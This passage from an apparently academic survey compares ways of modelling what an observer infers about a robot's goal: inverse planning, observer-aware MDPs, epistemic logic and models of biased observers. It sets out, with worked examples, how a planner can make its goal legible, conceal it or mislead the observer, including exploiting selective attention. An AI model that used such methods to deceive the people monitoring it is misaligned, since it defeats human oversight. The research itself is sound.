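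Baker and colleagues describe the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each outcome of an action, and the costs or rewards. A planning algorithm computes the expected value of each action for each goal, which is the negative of the expected cost of reaching that goal. The actor then chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, a rule known as *softmax*. For the robot's first move, where each action has a certain outcome, this rule is the formula at the start of the section. To study how people infer goals, the researchers compared the model with people's judgements about figures moving through mazes.

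They also tested three assumptions about goals, which give different explanations for why a robot enters the right aisle and then turns towards A. If the goal never changes, the observer has to attribute the detour to noise, as though the robot were bad at choosing routes. If the goal can change after each action, the robot may have wanted B and changed its mind. If the robot can have a subgoal on the way, it may have had something to do in the right aisle. None of the three assumptions covers a robot that chose the detour because someone was watching.

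Shvo and colleagues adapted the cost-difference likelihood from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. Ramírez and Geffner's previous method accepted a goal only if one of its optimal plans matched the observations. They show the weakness of that rule with an agent that wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not optimal for any of them, so the earlier method would rule out all six.

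The newer method puts each of its two plan costs, with and without the observations O, into an exponential:

P(O | G) = α e^(−βc(G, O))
P(not O | G) = α e^(−βc(G, not O))

Choosing α so that the two probabilities add up to 1 gives the formula that Shvo and colleagues used, which depends on Δ, the first cost minus the second. After six steps on the grid, Δ is 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C. With β = 1 and equal priors, C is then between seven and eight times as probable as A, but both are still possible.

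For the robot in the left aisle, Δ is 0 for room A and 2 for room B. The likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.12, and P(A) is 0.81 rather than 0.88. The difference comes from an approximation that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. Their method considers only the optimal plan that uses the left aisle and the optimal plan that avoids it. A robot bound for B has two good alternatives to the left aisle, the centre and the right, but the method counts them as one and so underestimates how unlikely that robot would be to take the left aisle. Misleading this observer by way of the right aisle is worthwhile only if w exceeds 6.5.

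Ramírez and Geffner compare plans that fit the observations with plans that don't, because a comparison with the cheapest plan overall can fail to distinguish between goals. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally and vertically, and its first move is straight up. Goals L, M and R are all above it, but only M is directly above. The move wastes nothing for any of the three goals, so they all look equally likely when compared with the cheapest plan. But an agent heading for L or R could also have started sideways without waste, while for M that would have made the path longer. An agent that wants M is therefore more likely to start by going up, and the cost difference makes M the most probable goal.

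Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains. With an optimal planner and half the actions observed, the true goal was always among the most probable. The optimal planner could be slow, though. In a domain where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, it took 1,423 seconds on average to infer the goal from half the actions. A fast planner that accepted the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but the right word was among the most probable only 54 per cent of the time. Shvo and colleagues' faster search lost accuracy for the same reason.

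### Scoring the whole journey

The posterior after one move matters less if the observer has many chances to revise it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined a score for the complete path of a robot arm. For a path ξ that takes time T and ends at the true goal G*, the score is

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t.

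The weight f(t) is highest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so paths that reveal the goal early score higher.

Suppose the left and centre routes to A both take six seconds, and halfway along each the robot makes a turn that leaves the observer certain of A. Until then, P(A) is 0.88 on the left route and 0.50 on the centre route. The simple averages over time are 0.94 and 0.75. Dragan and colleagues' weights give 0.91 and 0.63, which widens the gap from 0.19 to 0.29 because the routes differ only in the first half, which the weights count more heavily. Persiani and Hellström apply the same idea to separate steps instead of continuous time, using a weighted average over the stages of a plan.

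A score of this kind can also reward different beliefs at different times. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) generate animations by choosing actions for their effect on a simulated viewer who does inverse planning. In one animation, a robot should seem helpful in the first half and turn out to be obstructive in the second. For each step before the midpoint, the score adds the viewer's probability that the robot is helping, and for each step after, it adds the probability that the robot is hindering. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes a character to its goal and then keeps pushing until the character is trapped against a wall. The running example has a similar sequence, in which taking the right aisle raises P(B) to 0.88 and turning towards A then raises P(A) to 0.87.

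Research on deceptive path planning defines costs on the posterior and minimises them. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, set out two such costs from earlier work:

- For misleading: 1 + P(G*) − max P(G), where the maximum is over the false goals.
- For concealment: Σ |P(G) − P(G′)|, summed over pairs of candidate goals.

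The cost for misleading is 0 only when the observer is certain of one decoy. In the robot example it is 0.24 after the right aisle, 1 after the centre and 1.76 after the left. The cost for concealment is 0 after the centre aisle and equally high after the other two. The concealment cost doesn't solve the problem with three rooms, because it also assigns a lower cost to the posterior (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) than to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

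The planner minimises the expected total cost, subject to reaching the true goal with the highest possible probability. Without that condition, a robot trying to suggest B might go to B. Once the posterior is perfectly balanced, waiting adds nothing to the total cost, so a robot in the centre aisle could stay there for a long time. The earlier work therefore runs a second optimisation to find the quickest of the equally deceptive policies.

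Suttle and colleagues study an observer who can interfere, a case that Chakraborti and colleagues did not find in their 2018 survey. The observer can close parts of the map or make them harder to cross, and picks the change that should hinder the actor most, given the current posterior. The actor therefore benefits from paths that lead the observer to pick badly.

### A legible planner from existing software

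Persiani and Hellström use existing planning software to look for legible plans. Their work is older than its 2026 date suggests. It cites nothing later than 2020, and in a copy on their university's server, they give August 2021 as the date they accessed their test problems online. It therefore dates from about the same time as the first work on observer-aware decision processes, which appeared in 2021, and is not a response to it.

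Their likelihood uses a ratio of costs instead of a difference. For goal g and observed actions O,

R(O, g) = cost of the cheapest plan for g / cost of the cheapest plan for g that contains O.

The ratio R is 1 when the observed actions waste nothing and falls as they become more wasteful. The likelihood is proportional to e^(R/τ), a Boltzmann distribution with temperature τ. A lower τ, like a higher β, makes the observer react more strongly to waste. Persiani and Hellström normalise over the candidate goals, so with equal priors the result is the posterior.

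After the left aisle, the ratio R is 1 for room A and 6/8 for room B. With τ = 1, this makes P(A) 0.56, and τ has to be 1/8 to raise it to 0.88. Suppose a long corridor adds 100 units to every route. The left aisle still wastes 2 units for a robot bound for B, so a likelihood based on cost differences still gives 0.88. But the ratio for B is now 106/108, and P(A) falls to 0.54 with τ still at 1/8. Choosing between the two likelihoods therefore means assuming that observers judge waste either in absolute terms or as a share of the journey. The ratio also uses the cheapest plan overall as its standard, a comparison that Ramírez and Geffner rejected, so it gives L, M and R equal probabilities after the move straight up.

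The actor and the observer may model the task differently. Persiani and Hellström use a function T to translate the actor's planning problem, including its goals and plans, into the observer's model of the actor. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors have found obstacles that are missing from the commander's map. The robot chooses a route that looks legible on that map, even though it crosses some of the obstacles. Persiani and Hellström assume that every plan has exactly one valid description in the observer's model, and leave aside cases where the two models differ so much that the robot would have to explain itself.

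The planner first generates k different plans that reach the true goal, then translates them with T, and finally picks the one with the highest value of average legibility minus γ times cost. It computes legibility from the observer's model and cost from the actor's, and γ sets how much efficiency matters. It generates complete plans first because legibility can rise and fall as a plan unfolds, so choosing the most legible action at each step may not give the most legible plan. It compares only k plans, so it may miss a better one.

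Persiani and Hellström tested the planner on ten problems in each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. For each problem, they divided the legibility and cost of the chosen plan by those of the optimal plan. The table shows the average ratios for five of the domains, with k = 200 and an observer who sees every action.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Cost, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Cost, γ = 0.01 |
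|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The very long plans in logistics and blocks-world come from loops. Repeating some actions keeps raising the score, so the planner goes on repeating them when cost doesn't count. Having more plans to choose from makes this worse. Across all nine domains, going from 100 to 200 plans raised the average legibility ratio from 1.43 to 1.54 and the average cost ratio from 1.47 to 2.09. At γ = 0.1, the chosen plans were hardly longer or more legible than the optimal ones. The trade-off can be mild, as in Campus, where most of the gain is available for 10 per cent more cost.

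Persiani and Hellström conclude that lengthening a plan could always make it more legible, but their results for intrusion detection are an exception, at least when the observer sees everything. When the simulated observer missed 60 per cent of the actions and their details, the legibility ratio rose to 1.17 in intrusion detection and fell to 1.31 in logistics. They suggest that missing information harms legibility less in domains where some actions serve only one goal, and say that the effect is hard to predict.

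The legibility ratios are also hard to interpret in terms of belief. Persiani and Hellström calculate them with cross-entropy, here −log P(G*), which falls as the observer becomes more certain of the true goal. They do not explain how they turn this into a score that rises. A ratio of 1.58 therefore shows that the chosen plan was more legible than the optimal one, but not how much more probable the observer found the true goal.

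### Observer-aware decision processes

When actions can have more than one outcome, the robot needs a *policy*, a rule that selects an action for every situation, instead of a fixed plan. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the reward depends only on the state and the action, so it cannot depend on what an observer thinks. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, removed this restriction with the *observer-aware MDP* (OAMDP). They offer it as a simpler alternative to interactive models in which agents reason about one another's reasoning.

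An OAMDP keeps the states, actions and outcome probabilities of an MDP and adds three things:

- a set of types, such as the candidate goals;
- a function that gives the observer's belief about the type after any history of states and actions;
- a reward for the actor that depends on the state, the action and that belief.

The belief function usually follows Baker and colleagues. For each type, the actor solves the MDP the observer assumes, converts the solution into a softmax policy and applies Bayes' rule to what has happened. The robot's states are its positions, its types are A and B, and the belief after the first move is the posterior in the first table. A reward of w · P(B) minus the cost of each step makes the robot mislead the observer. Replacing P(B) with P(A) or the entropy gives the other two aims without changing the observer.

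The actor can solve this problem as an ordinary MDP if each state also includes the observer's current belief. But beliefs vary continuously, so there are far more states, and the best achievable value can jump when the belief changes only slightly. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gives two algorithms that discretise the problem and have theoretical guarantees. The second, which concentrates on promising states, performed about as well as an existing method without guarantees.

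### An observer who sees only part of the journey

The original OAMDP assumes that the observer sees every state and action. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops this assumption. After each step, the observer receives only an observation o, which may be "nothing seen". The actor knows the full state and what the observer has seen, so it can track the observer's belief exactly.

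The true goal is now a hidden part of the state. The observer has a belief b over all states and updates it by

b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) b(s).

From right to left, the formula multiplies the observer's old belief in each state s by the probability π that the expected softmax policy selects action a there, the probability T that the action leads to s′, and the probability O of the observation o given that transition. P(A) is the sum of the new belief over every state in which the goal is A.

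Under this rule, seeing nothing is also evidence. Suppose the robot's observer can see only the left aisle. A robot bound for A stays out of sight, by taking the centre or right aisle, with probability 0.53, and one bound for B does so with probability 0.94. When the robot does not appear, P(B) rises to 0.64. Taking the centre aisle now partly misleads the observer without adding to the path cost, and the entropy of the observer's belief after this choice falls from 1 bit to 0.94. The right aisle has the same effect as the centre but a path cost 2 units higher, so it is no longer worth taking at any value of w.

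For legibility, Lepers and colleagues use a reward that they describe as minus the Euclidean distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. With full visibility, this reward would be −0.17 after the left aisle, −0.71 after the centre and −1.25 after the right. Their printed formula also takes the square root of the distance, which ranks any two beliefs in the same order but could change which of two journeys has the higher total reward.

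Under this reward, once the observer is nearly certain, each further step carries almost no penalty, so the actor has little reason to finish. This weakness resembles the loops in Persiani and Hellström's plans. Lepers and colleagues therefore add the ordinary penalty for moving, which is 0.01 per step in their tests. They show that if every step before the end carries a penalty of at least some fixed size, the best policy reaches the goal even without discounting later rewards.

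Their main legibility test is a maze with three possible goals in which the observer can see only one row of cells. When the true goal is on the left, the actor goes to the leftmost visible cell, then steps out of sight and back several times before going on to the goal. Disappearing from that cell also helps the observer infer the goal, since an actor bound for another goal would probably have appeared in the next cell along. When the true goal is in the middle, the actor does the same at a cell in the middle of the row. The table gives the total reward, including movement costs, and values closer to zero are better.

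| Test | Observer-aware policy | Cheapest route | Softmax policy the observer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal on the left | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Goal in the middle | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Separate maze, visible cells seen half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 | −4.32 |

The lowest-cost route is a fairer baseline than the softmax policy, which sometimes makes pointless moves. The improvement over that route is between 7 and 13 per cent, though Lepers and colleagues emphasise the large gap between the first and last columns. Movement cost rises modestly for the left goal, from 0.13 to 0.15, and more for the middle goal, from 0.11 to 0.18. The tests also use the same observer that the planner was designed for. This observer keeps expecting an efficient traveller with occasional lapses, even after watching the actor step in and out of view, and a person might draw a different conclusion from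 that behaviour.

The separate maze has a short path to the left goal and a longer path with more visible cells. If the observer always sees an actor in a visible cell, the actor takes the short path. If the observer sees it there only half the time, the actor takes the longer path, which gives it more chances to be seen without waiting.

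## What each formulation records about the observer

After the robot enters the left aisle, the event model contains an arrow from the actual world to a world where the goal is A, and inverse planning represents the observer's belief as the number 0.88. Both describe an observer who has drawn the right conclusion, but they leave out different things about that observer. The table compares DEL without plausibility rankings to inverse planning with a single observer. One row concerns *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

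| Point of comparison | DEL | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees which action | arrows between events, for each agent | probability of each observation |
| False belief | arrows only to worlds unlike the actual one | high probability for a false goal |
| Beliefs about others' beliefs | yes, to any depth | not in the posterior |
| Common knowledge | expressible as a formula | assumed, not expressed |
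| Degree of confidence | none | a number for each goal |
| Prior expectations | which goals are possible | a prior probability for each goal |
| Action costs | only through hand-written preconditions | in the likelihood |
| Tolerance of mistakes | chosen when writing the preconditions | the rationality parameter β |
| Step from action to goal | stipulated | derived from costs and β |

The rows about other agents' beliefs matter even with one actor and one observer. Suppose the robot takes the right aisle in the two-event model. The observer's arrow leads to a world where the goal is B, and from there every chain of arrows, for either agent, stays in that world. The observer therefore believes, without suspicion, that the goal is B and that this is common ground with the robot.

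The posterior, P(B) = 0.88, does not record that information. It would be the same whether the robot thought the observer was watching or looking the other way. An event model would distinguish the two situations by giving the robot different arrows. This matters because only a robot that knows it is being watched can mislead the observer on purpose.

### What planners include in practice

The table shows what each formalism can express, but published planners often use less. The formula for inverse planning includes prior probabilities, but *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) notes that researchers typically assume equal priors, which cancel out. Chakraborti and colleagues found in 2018 that the observer's tolerance of mistakes was also rarely modelled, since almost all the work they surveyed assumed perfectly rational observers. One exception used the exponential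 kind of noisy rationality, and two projects used people's feedback on plans to learn what observers expect. They also suggested modelling people who can look only a limited number of steps ahead, but found little work on observers' computing power.

Epistemic planners can include costs. Although an event model does not represent costs, the planners that Shvo and colleagues used for goal recognition computed them for whole plans. Epistemic planners less often include probabilities. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) lists recent work on epistemic planning, including work on its complexity, higher-order belief and revision, and classes it as non-probabilistic.

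### A move that suits neither goal

A small change to the costs makes the two formulations disagree.

| First move | Total cost to reach A | Total cost to reach B |
|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | 7 | 9 |
| Centre aisle | 6 | 6 |
| Right aisle | 9 | 7 |

The centre aisle is now the optimal route to either room. If the interpreted event for the left aisle still requires the move to be optimal for the robot's goal, no world satisfies its precondition. The robot can enter the aisle, but the observer is left with no accessible world and so believes every proposition. Entering the right aisle has the same effect, so concealment is the only aim the robot can achieve without making the observer's beliefs inconsistent.

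The exponential likelihood has no such difficulty. With β = 1, the probability of taking the left aisle is 0.26 for a robot bound for A and 0.035 for one bound for B. P(A) is therefore 0.88, as it was with the original costs, because the left aisle still costs 2 units more for B than for A. However, the left aisle, which is the legible route, now costs 1 unit more than the centre, so it is worth taking only if making the observer certain of A is worth more than about 2.6 units.

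A modeller could fix the event model by letting the observer tolerate some waste. Taking the left aisle wastes 1 unit if the goal is A and 3 if it is B, so a tolerance of at least 1 but less than 3 restores the precondition gA. With the original costs, the tolerance had to be less than 2. A tolerance of 1 works in both layouts, but the modeller has to check the costs to know that.

The breakdown of the strict model shows that the robot has done something the observer cannot explain. A posterior can hide this. Suppose both side aisles cost another 10 units, whichever room the robot wants. The left aisle now wastes 11 units for A and 13 for B, and P(A) is still 0.88. Yet the observer would have expected to see this move only about once in 100,000 journeys, and a person might conclude that the robot was broken or had some other errand. Inverse planning computes the probability of the move as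 the denominator in Bayes' rule, but the posterior over goals doesn't include it, so a planner that maximises P(A) would overlook the observer's surprise.

### Belief as a high probability

The simplest way to translate between the two formulations is to say that the observer believes a statement when they assign it a probability of at least t. With t = 0.8, each first move makes the same formula true as in the original event model. With t = 0.9, the left aisle no longer achieves legibility, because the observer assigns A a probability of only 0.88. The formula for concealment is then true after every first move, including the left aisle, although the observer considers A more than seven times as probable as B.

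Whether a plan counts as legible also depends on β. At t = 0.9, the left aisle is legible only if β is at least about 1.1. A modeller who replaces hand-written preconditions with a threshold therefore still has to choose t and β, and the choice of t can determine whether a plan counts as open or secretive.

Threshold beliefs also break a rule of the logic. Suppose there are three rooms and the observer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. At t = 0.8, the observer believes that the goal is not B and that it is not C, since each has probability 0.85. Only A is left, but the observer doesn't believe that the goal is A, because 0.7 is below the threshold. An agent in the usual logic of belief would conclude that it is. Wang proves a weaker rule, that if a statement φ has probability at least x and "φ implies ψ" has probability at least y, then ψ has probability at least x + y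 − 1. Here that gives 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.7, which is exactly the probability of A.

With more rooms, the observer's beliefs can contradict one another. If five rooms are equally probable, each has a 0.8 probability of not being the goal, so the observer believes that each room is not the goal. The observer also believes that one of the five is the goal. This is the lottery paradox, in which someone believes that each ticket in a fair lottery will lose but also that one will win.

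The paradox causes a problem for the stronger formula for concealment, which required ¬Bₒ¬g for every candidate goal g. At t = 0.8, each goal would need a probability above 0.2, but five rooms cannot all exceed 0.2. Even an observer who knows nothing about the robot's goal would therefore not count as leaving every goal open. Requiring every goal to meet a minimum probability set separately from t, and well below 1 − t, avoids the problem.

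The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* uses the lottery to show that the threshold t must be 1 if belief is closed under conjunction for any number of tickets. But under the exponential likelihood, neither room ever reaches probability 1, so every first move would count as concealment. A threshold of 1 also brings back the difficulty of correcting a false belief. If the observer gives B probability 1 and then learns that the goal is A, Bayes' rule requires division by zero.

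Baltag and Smets avoid that division by starting from conditional probabilities, which can be defined even when the condition has probability 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their proof that these models correspond to plausibility models with the same knowledge and beliefs. Making probability behave like logical belief therefore brings back the ranking of worlds that lets a misled observer recover in the logical version.

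If the possible worlds include every goal with a probability above zero, they omit how probable the observer thinks each goal is, which matters for concealment. For example, the posteriors (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over three rooms both leave three goals possible, so the observer has the same three arrows and both plans count as 3-ambiguous. But an observer who guessed the most probable room would be right 98 per cent of the time with the first posterior and a third of the time with the second. Their entropies are 0.16 and 1.58 bits. A threshold of 0.8 on the highest probability separates these two cases, but would still count (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) as concealment.

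### Probabilities inside event models

The two formulations can also be combined. Kooi published a probabilistic DEL for public announcements in 2003, and van Benthem published one in the same year for public events with known probabilities. van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, brought these together and distinguished three kinds of probability:

- *Prior probability* is how probable an agent considers each world before the event.
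- *Occurrence probability* is how likely an event is to happen in a given world.
- *Observation probability* is how probable an agent considers it, from what the agent saw, that a particular event is the one taking place.

In their example of observation probability, someone sees a colleague reading a letter that either accepts or rejects a grant application. The colleague looks smug, which makes an acceptance more probable.

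The new worlds are pairs of an old world s and an event e, as in the ordinary product update. An agent's new probability for a pair is proportional to

prior(s) × occurrence(e in s) × observation(e).

For the robot with its original costs, the worlds are A and B and the events are the three aisles. The exponential likelihood gives the occurrence probabilities. If the observer clearly sees the robot enter the left aisle, that event has observation probability 1 and the others have 0. Only the two pairs with that event have positive weight: 0.5 × 0.468 for A and 0.5 × 0.063 for B. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, which is the posterior from inverse planning.

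The third factor matters when the observer has a poor view. Suppose the robot enters the left aisle and the observer's glimpse gives observation probabilities of 0.7 for left and 0.3 for centre.

| World and event | Prior | Occurrence | Observation | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.7 | 0.502 |
| A, centre | 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.3 | 0.215 |
| B, left | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.7 | 0.068 |
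| B, centre | 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.3 | 0.215 |

P(A) is now 0.72, so the left aisle is no longer legible at t = 0.8. The probability that the robot went left is now 0.57, below the observer's 0.7, because the centre aisle was more likely beforehand. If the 0.7 already takes that into account, the appropriate method is *Jeffrey's rule*, which keeps the probability of left at 0.7 and makes P(A) 0.77. Van Benthem and colleagues discuss both rules and show that a weighted version of their rule includes Jeffrey's as a special case.

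That version raises each kind of probability to a power between 0 and 1. An observer who gives occurrence probabilities a power of 0 ignores how likely each goal makes the move, as long as the move is possible. Since any robot can enter any aisle, this observer learns nothing from the first move, like the observer in the event model without preconditions. With the original costs, a power of one half gives P(A) = 0.73 after the robot enters the left aisle, the same as setting β to 0.5. However, the power describes how much the observer relies on this kind of evidence, while β describes how efficient the observer expects the robot to be.

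In the combined language, the formula Kₐ(Pₒ(gB) ≥ 0.8) means that the robot knows the observer gives B a probability of at least 0.8. This formula is true after the robot takes the right aisle. A belief goal can therefore include both a degree of confidence and a belief about someone else's belief. The observer can also be misled without being mistaken about which event occurred, so the robot's move no longer needs a separate interpreted event.

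This simplification works only if the likelihood is never zero. In the system of van Benthem and colleagues, the occurrence probability determines both what can happen and what the observer expects. If the observer expected strictly optimal moves, taking the right aisle would have probability 0 for a robot bound for A, and the update would make that move impossible. The modeller would again need separate events for what the robot does and how the observer interprets it.

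The occurrence probabilities are also the same for every agent, and van Benthem and colleagues suggest thinking of them as objective frequencies. The exponential likelihood instead describes how the observer expects the robot to behave. The observer gives the right aisle a probability of 6 per cent, but a robot that has decided to mislead takes it every time. Van Benthem and colleagues can represent an observer who is unsure which process is at work by treating events as pairs, such as a truth-teller making a statement and a liar making the same statement. An efficient robot and a deceptive one entering the same aisle could be two such events.

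### Knowing the value of the goal

The formula for concealment grows with the number of rooms, because it includes a separate condition for each room that the observer does not believe it is the goal. Logics of *knowing value* allow a shorter formula. They treat the goal as a quantity with an unknown value, like a password, and have an operator for knowing that value. In the usual versions, an agent knows the value if it is the same in every world the agent considers possible.

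Wang replaces that agreement between worlds with a probability threshold. The formula Kvₒ^η(goal) is true if the observer assigns a probability of at least η to exactly one value of the goal. The threshold η must be above one half so that two values can't both reach it. With η = 0.5, A and B would both reach it after the centre aisle. Statements about ordinary facts have their own threshold, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

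Wang's example is an attacker trying to infer a private attribute, such as someone's income bracket. If the attacker assigns probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 to three possible values, the attacker has settled on the first value at a threshold of η = 0.6. With 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, the attacker hasn't settled on any value at any permitted threshold.

Concealment then becomes ¬Kvₒ^η(goal), however many rooms there are. With η = 0.8, this formula is true after the centre aisle and false after the other two. Like the longer formula, it doesn't guarantee that every room remains possible. Its opposite, Kvₒ^η(goal), doesn't distinguish legibility from misleading, because the observer may settle on the wrong room. The operator therefore expresses a kind of belief rather than knowledge, despite its name. To separate legibility from misleading, the belief goal must also specify which room the observer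 has settled on.

The logic doesn't guarantee that agents know their own probabilities, either. An observer could give A a probability of 0.88 while giving a low probability to the statement "I give A at least 0.8". Van Benthem and colleagues also allow this, but note that it cannot happen if an agent has the same probabilities in all the worlds it cannot tell apart. Wang's language has no operator for actions, so a planner would need an update rule from elsewhere to determine how a move changes what the observer has settled on.

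### What a fallible observer will believe

Researchers can use inverse planning to infer which goal the actor most probably has, or to predict which goal an observer will think it has. Masters and colleagues argue that researchers have tended to treat these as the same problem by assuming an infallible observer. For a robot meant to be legible or misleading, the observer's belief matters even when it is wrong. Masters and colleagues call predicting that belief *extended goal recognition*, and they add confirmation bias, selective attention and forgetting to the model. The modelled observer can therefore form a false belief even when every action was in plain view.

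A second paper with the main title *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) draws on stage magic. Magicians lead one audience after another to the same false conclusion without knowing anything about the individuals, even though the audience expects a trick. This is good evidence that some errors are predictable, but it doesn't show that people's beliefs follow any particular formula.

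To model confirmation bias, Masters and colleagues use the posterior after each observation as the prior for the next. They multiply each goal's prior by e^(−β × extra cost), where the extra cost is how much the journey so far has wasted if that is the robot's goal. Suppose β is 1, the goals start with equal priors, and the robot enters the right aisle, wasting 2 units if its goal is A and none if it is B. P(B) is now 0.88. The robot then turns towards A, bringing the total waste to 2 units for A and 4 for B. Their method now gives P(A) as 0.50, while judging the whole journey from equal priors gives 0.88.

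The method counts the right aisle twice, once in the prior and again in the cost of the whole journey, although they present it as a more careful treatment of priors. Bayes' rule would multiply the old posterior by the probability of the turn alone, which gives 0.88. The method is therefore better understood as a model of a human error than as a correction to earlier work, and they acknowledge that this reasoning may be mistaken.

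β also varies with the observer's confidence. It is 1 when the latest move fits the goal the observer already favours, and falls exponentially with the cost the move adds to reaching that goal. The turn towards A adds 4 units to the cost of reaching B, so β drops to 0.02 and P(A) only reaches 0.12. The observer still believes the goal is B after seeing the robot turn away from it, much like the sceptical addressee in the logic of lying.

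In one of the paper's grid examples, an agent zigzags between two goals before reaching a third. With a fixed β and equal priors, the goal it has reached is the most probable, at 0.49. In the extended model, that goal has probability 0.04, and the goal the agent first seemed to approach has 0.96. An observer with these beliefs would be disregarding the agent's arrival, which seems extremely biased. The paper illustrates the model with calculated examples and doesn't test it on people.

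When several events happen at once, an observer with selective attention remembers only the one with the highest product of intensity and relevance. Relevance is how well an event fits an efficient route to some known goal. An actor could therefore stage a conspicuous, sensible-looking journey to one place while making its real journey to another.

Memories also fade at a fixed rate until the observer loses them, so the remembered journey may begin partway along the real one. Forgetting doesn't always help a deceiver. If the robot's observer forgets the first move but keeps the belief it produced, and β stays at 1, the observer counts the right aisle only once. The turn towards A then raises P(A) to 0.88, the same value Bayes' rule gives for an observer who remembers everything.

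## Why the same actions serve openness and deception

A planner that cares what an observer believes has to keep track of both the world and the belief. Its search therefore runs over pairs (s, b), where s is the state of the world and b is the observer's belief. An action a leads from one pair to the next in two steps:

s′ = T(s, a)
b′ = U(b, O(a, s′))

T gives the action's effect on the world, O gives what the observer sees of it, and U is the rule the observer uses to revise the belief. U is the product update in the event models and Bayes' rule with the exponential likelihood in inverse planning. The aim is applied only afterwards, as a pass-or-fail test or a score for each pair. Since T, O and U do not depend on the aim, changing it does not change the pairs or the steps between them.

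The robot's first move can take it into any of three aisles, and each leads to a different new pair. A planner built for legibility generates all three pairs and picks the one from the left aisle. To make the planner mislead, a programmer only has to replace P(A) with P(B) in the score, or Bₒ gA with gA ∧ Bₒ gB in the test. A model of the observer that is accurate enough for one aim is therefore accurate enough for the others, although a given layout may contain no pair that passes a particular test.

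### Counting the goals that remain possible

The 2019 version of *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* builds a planner on this separation. Its *controlled observability planning problem* consists of a planning domain, n candidate goals, a set of observation symbols and a function O that assigns one symbol to each combination of an action and the state it leads to. Several combinations can share a symbol, and the observer cannot tell those apart. The observer knows the whole problem except which candidate goal is the true one.

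The observer's belief is a set of states. It begins with every state that fits the first observation, and after each further observation o it becomes

b′ = {ŝ′ : some action â leads from some ŝ in b to ŝ′, and O(â, ŝ′) = o}.

Every solution must reach the true goal. After a k-ambiguous plan, at least k candidate goals are each true in some state of the observer's final belief, and after a j-legible plan, at most j are.

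In the paper's example, an observer knows a port's initial stock of crates. The observer's sensors show when a crate is loaded onto a ship or new cargo arrives, but not which crates are involved. If the port loads the sensitive crate before taking in new cargo, the observer can work out which crate is on the ship from what remains, but not if the new cargo comes first. The two plans have the same actions and the same cost, so whether the observer can identify the loaded crate depends only on the order.

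This observer does not expect efficiency and judges only after the plan has ended. If its sensors show which room the robot is in at that point, every completed plan is 1-legible. If they show only that the robot has entered a room, every completed plan is 2-ambiguous.

### One search with two goal tests

Each node in the search holds the actor's actual state, the observer's full belief and a sample of Δ states from that belief, always including the actual one. The planner starts with Δ = 1 and adds 1 whenever the search runs out of nodes. At Δ = 1, it drops any new path to a state it has already visited, even if that path leaves the observer with a different belief. Larger samples let it keep such paths, though it found most of its solutions in the paper's tests at Δ = 1.

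Two parts of the algorithm depend on the aim. One is the goal test, which requires either at least k goals or at most j. The other is the heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost that guides the search:

concealment: h = h(true goal, from s) + h(k − 1 decoys, from b)
legibility: h = h(true goal, from s) + h(j − 1 permitted goals, from b) − h(n − j other goals, from b)

The minus sign steers the observer's belief away from the goals that the plan should rule out.

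The 2018 version of *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* gives some of the resulting plans. Four blocks stand in a stack, B on C on A on D, and the actor wants A on B. The other candidate goals are B on C and D on C. The observer sees what kind of action occurs but not which block it involves. The shortest plan has six actions. The 3-ambiguous plan has twelve, consisting of the shortest plan followed by six more actions that move C and D. The 2-legible plan has eight and starts with the same four actions as the other two.

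The rule also holds for a cooking robot described in the same version, although its domain contains separate "obfuscated" and "legible" actions for picking up a container. The robot wants to add sugar, and the human should either recognise this or be unable to tell sugar from salt. To conceal the ingredient, the robot asks the human to stir, which distracts them, and then picks up an unlabelled container of sugar. To reveal it, the robot asks the human to pass the labelled sugar. The names of the two pick-up actions describe how the robot would normally use them. Their preconditions concern the human's attention and the labels, not the robot's aim, so both actions are available whichever aim the robot has.

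The framework also covers an observer who knows the goal and wants to know the actions. To hide the actions, the actor looks for observations that fit several very different plans, and the heuristic subtracts the smallest distance between any two of those plans. To reveal them, the actor looks for observations that fit only similar plans, and the heuristic adds the largest distance between any two.

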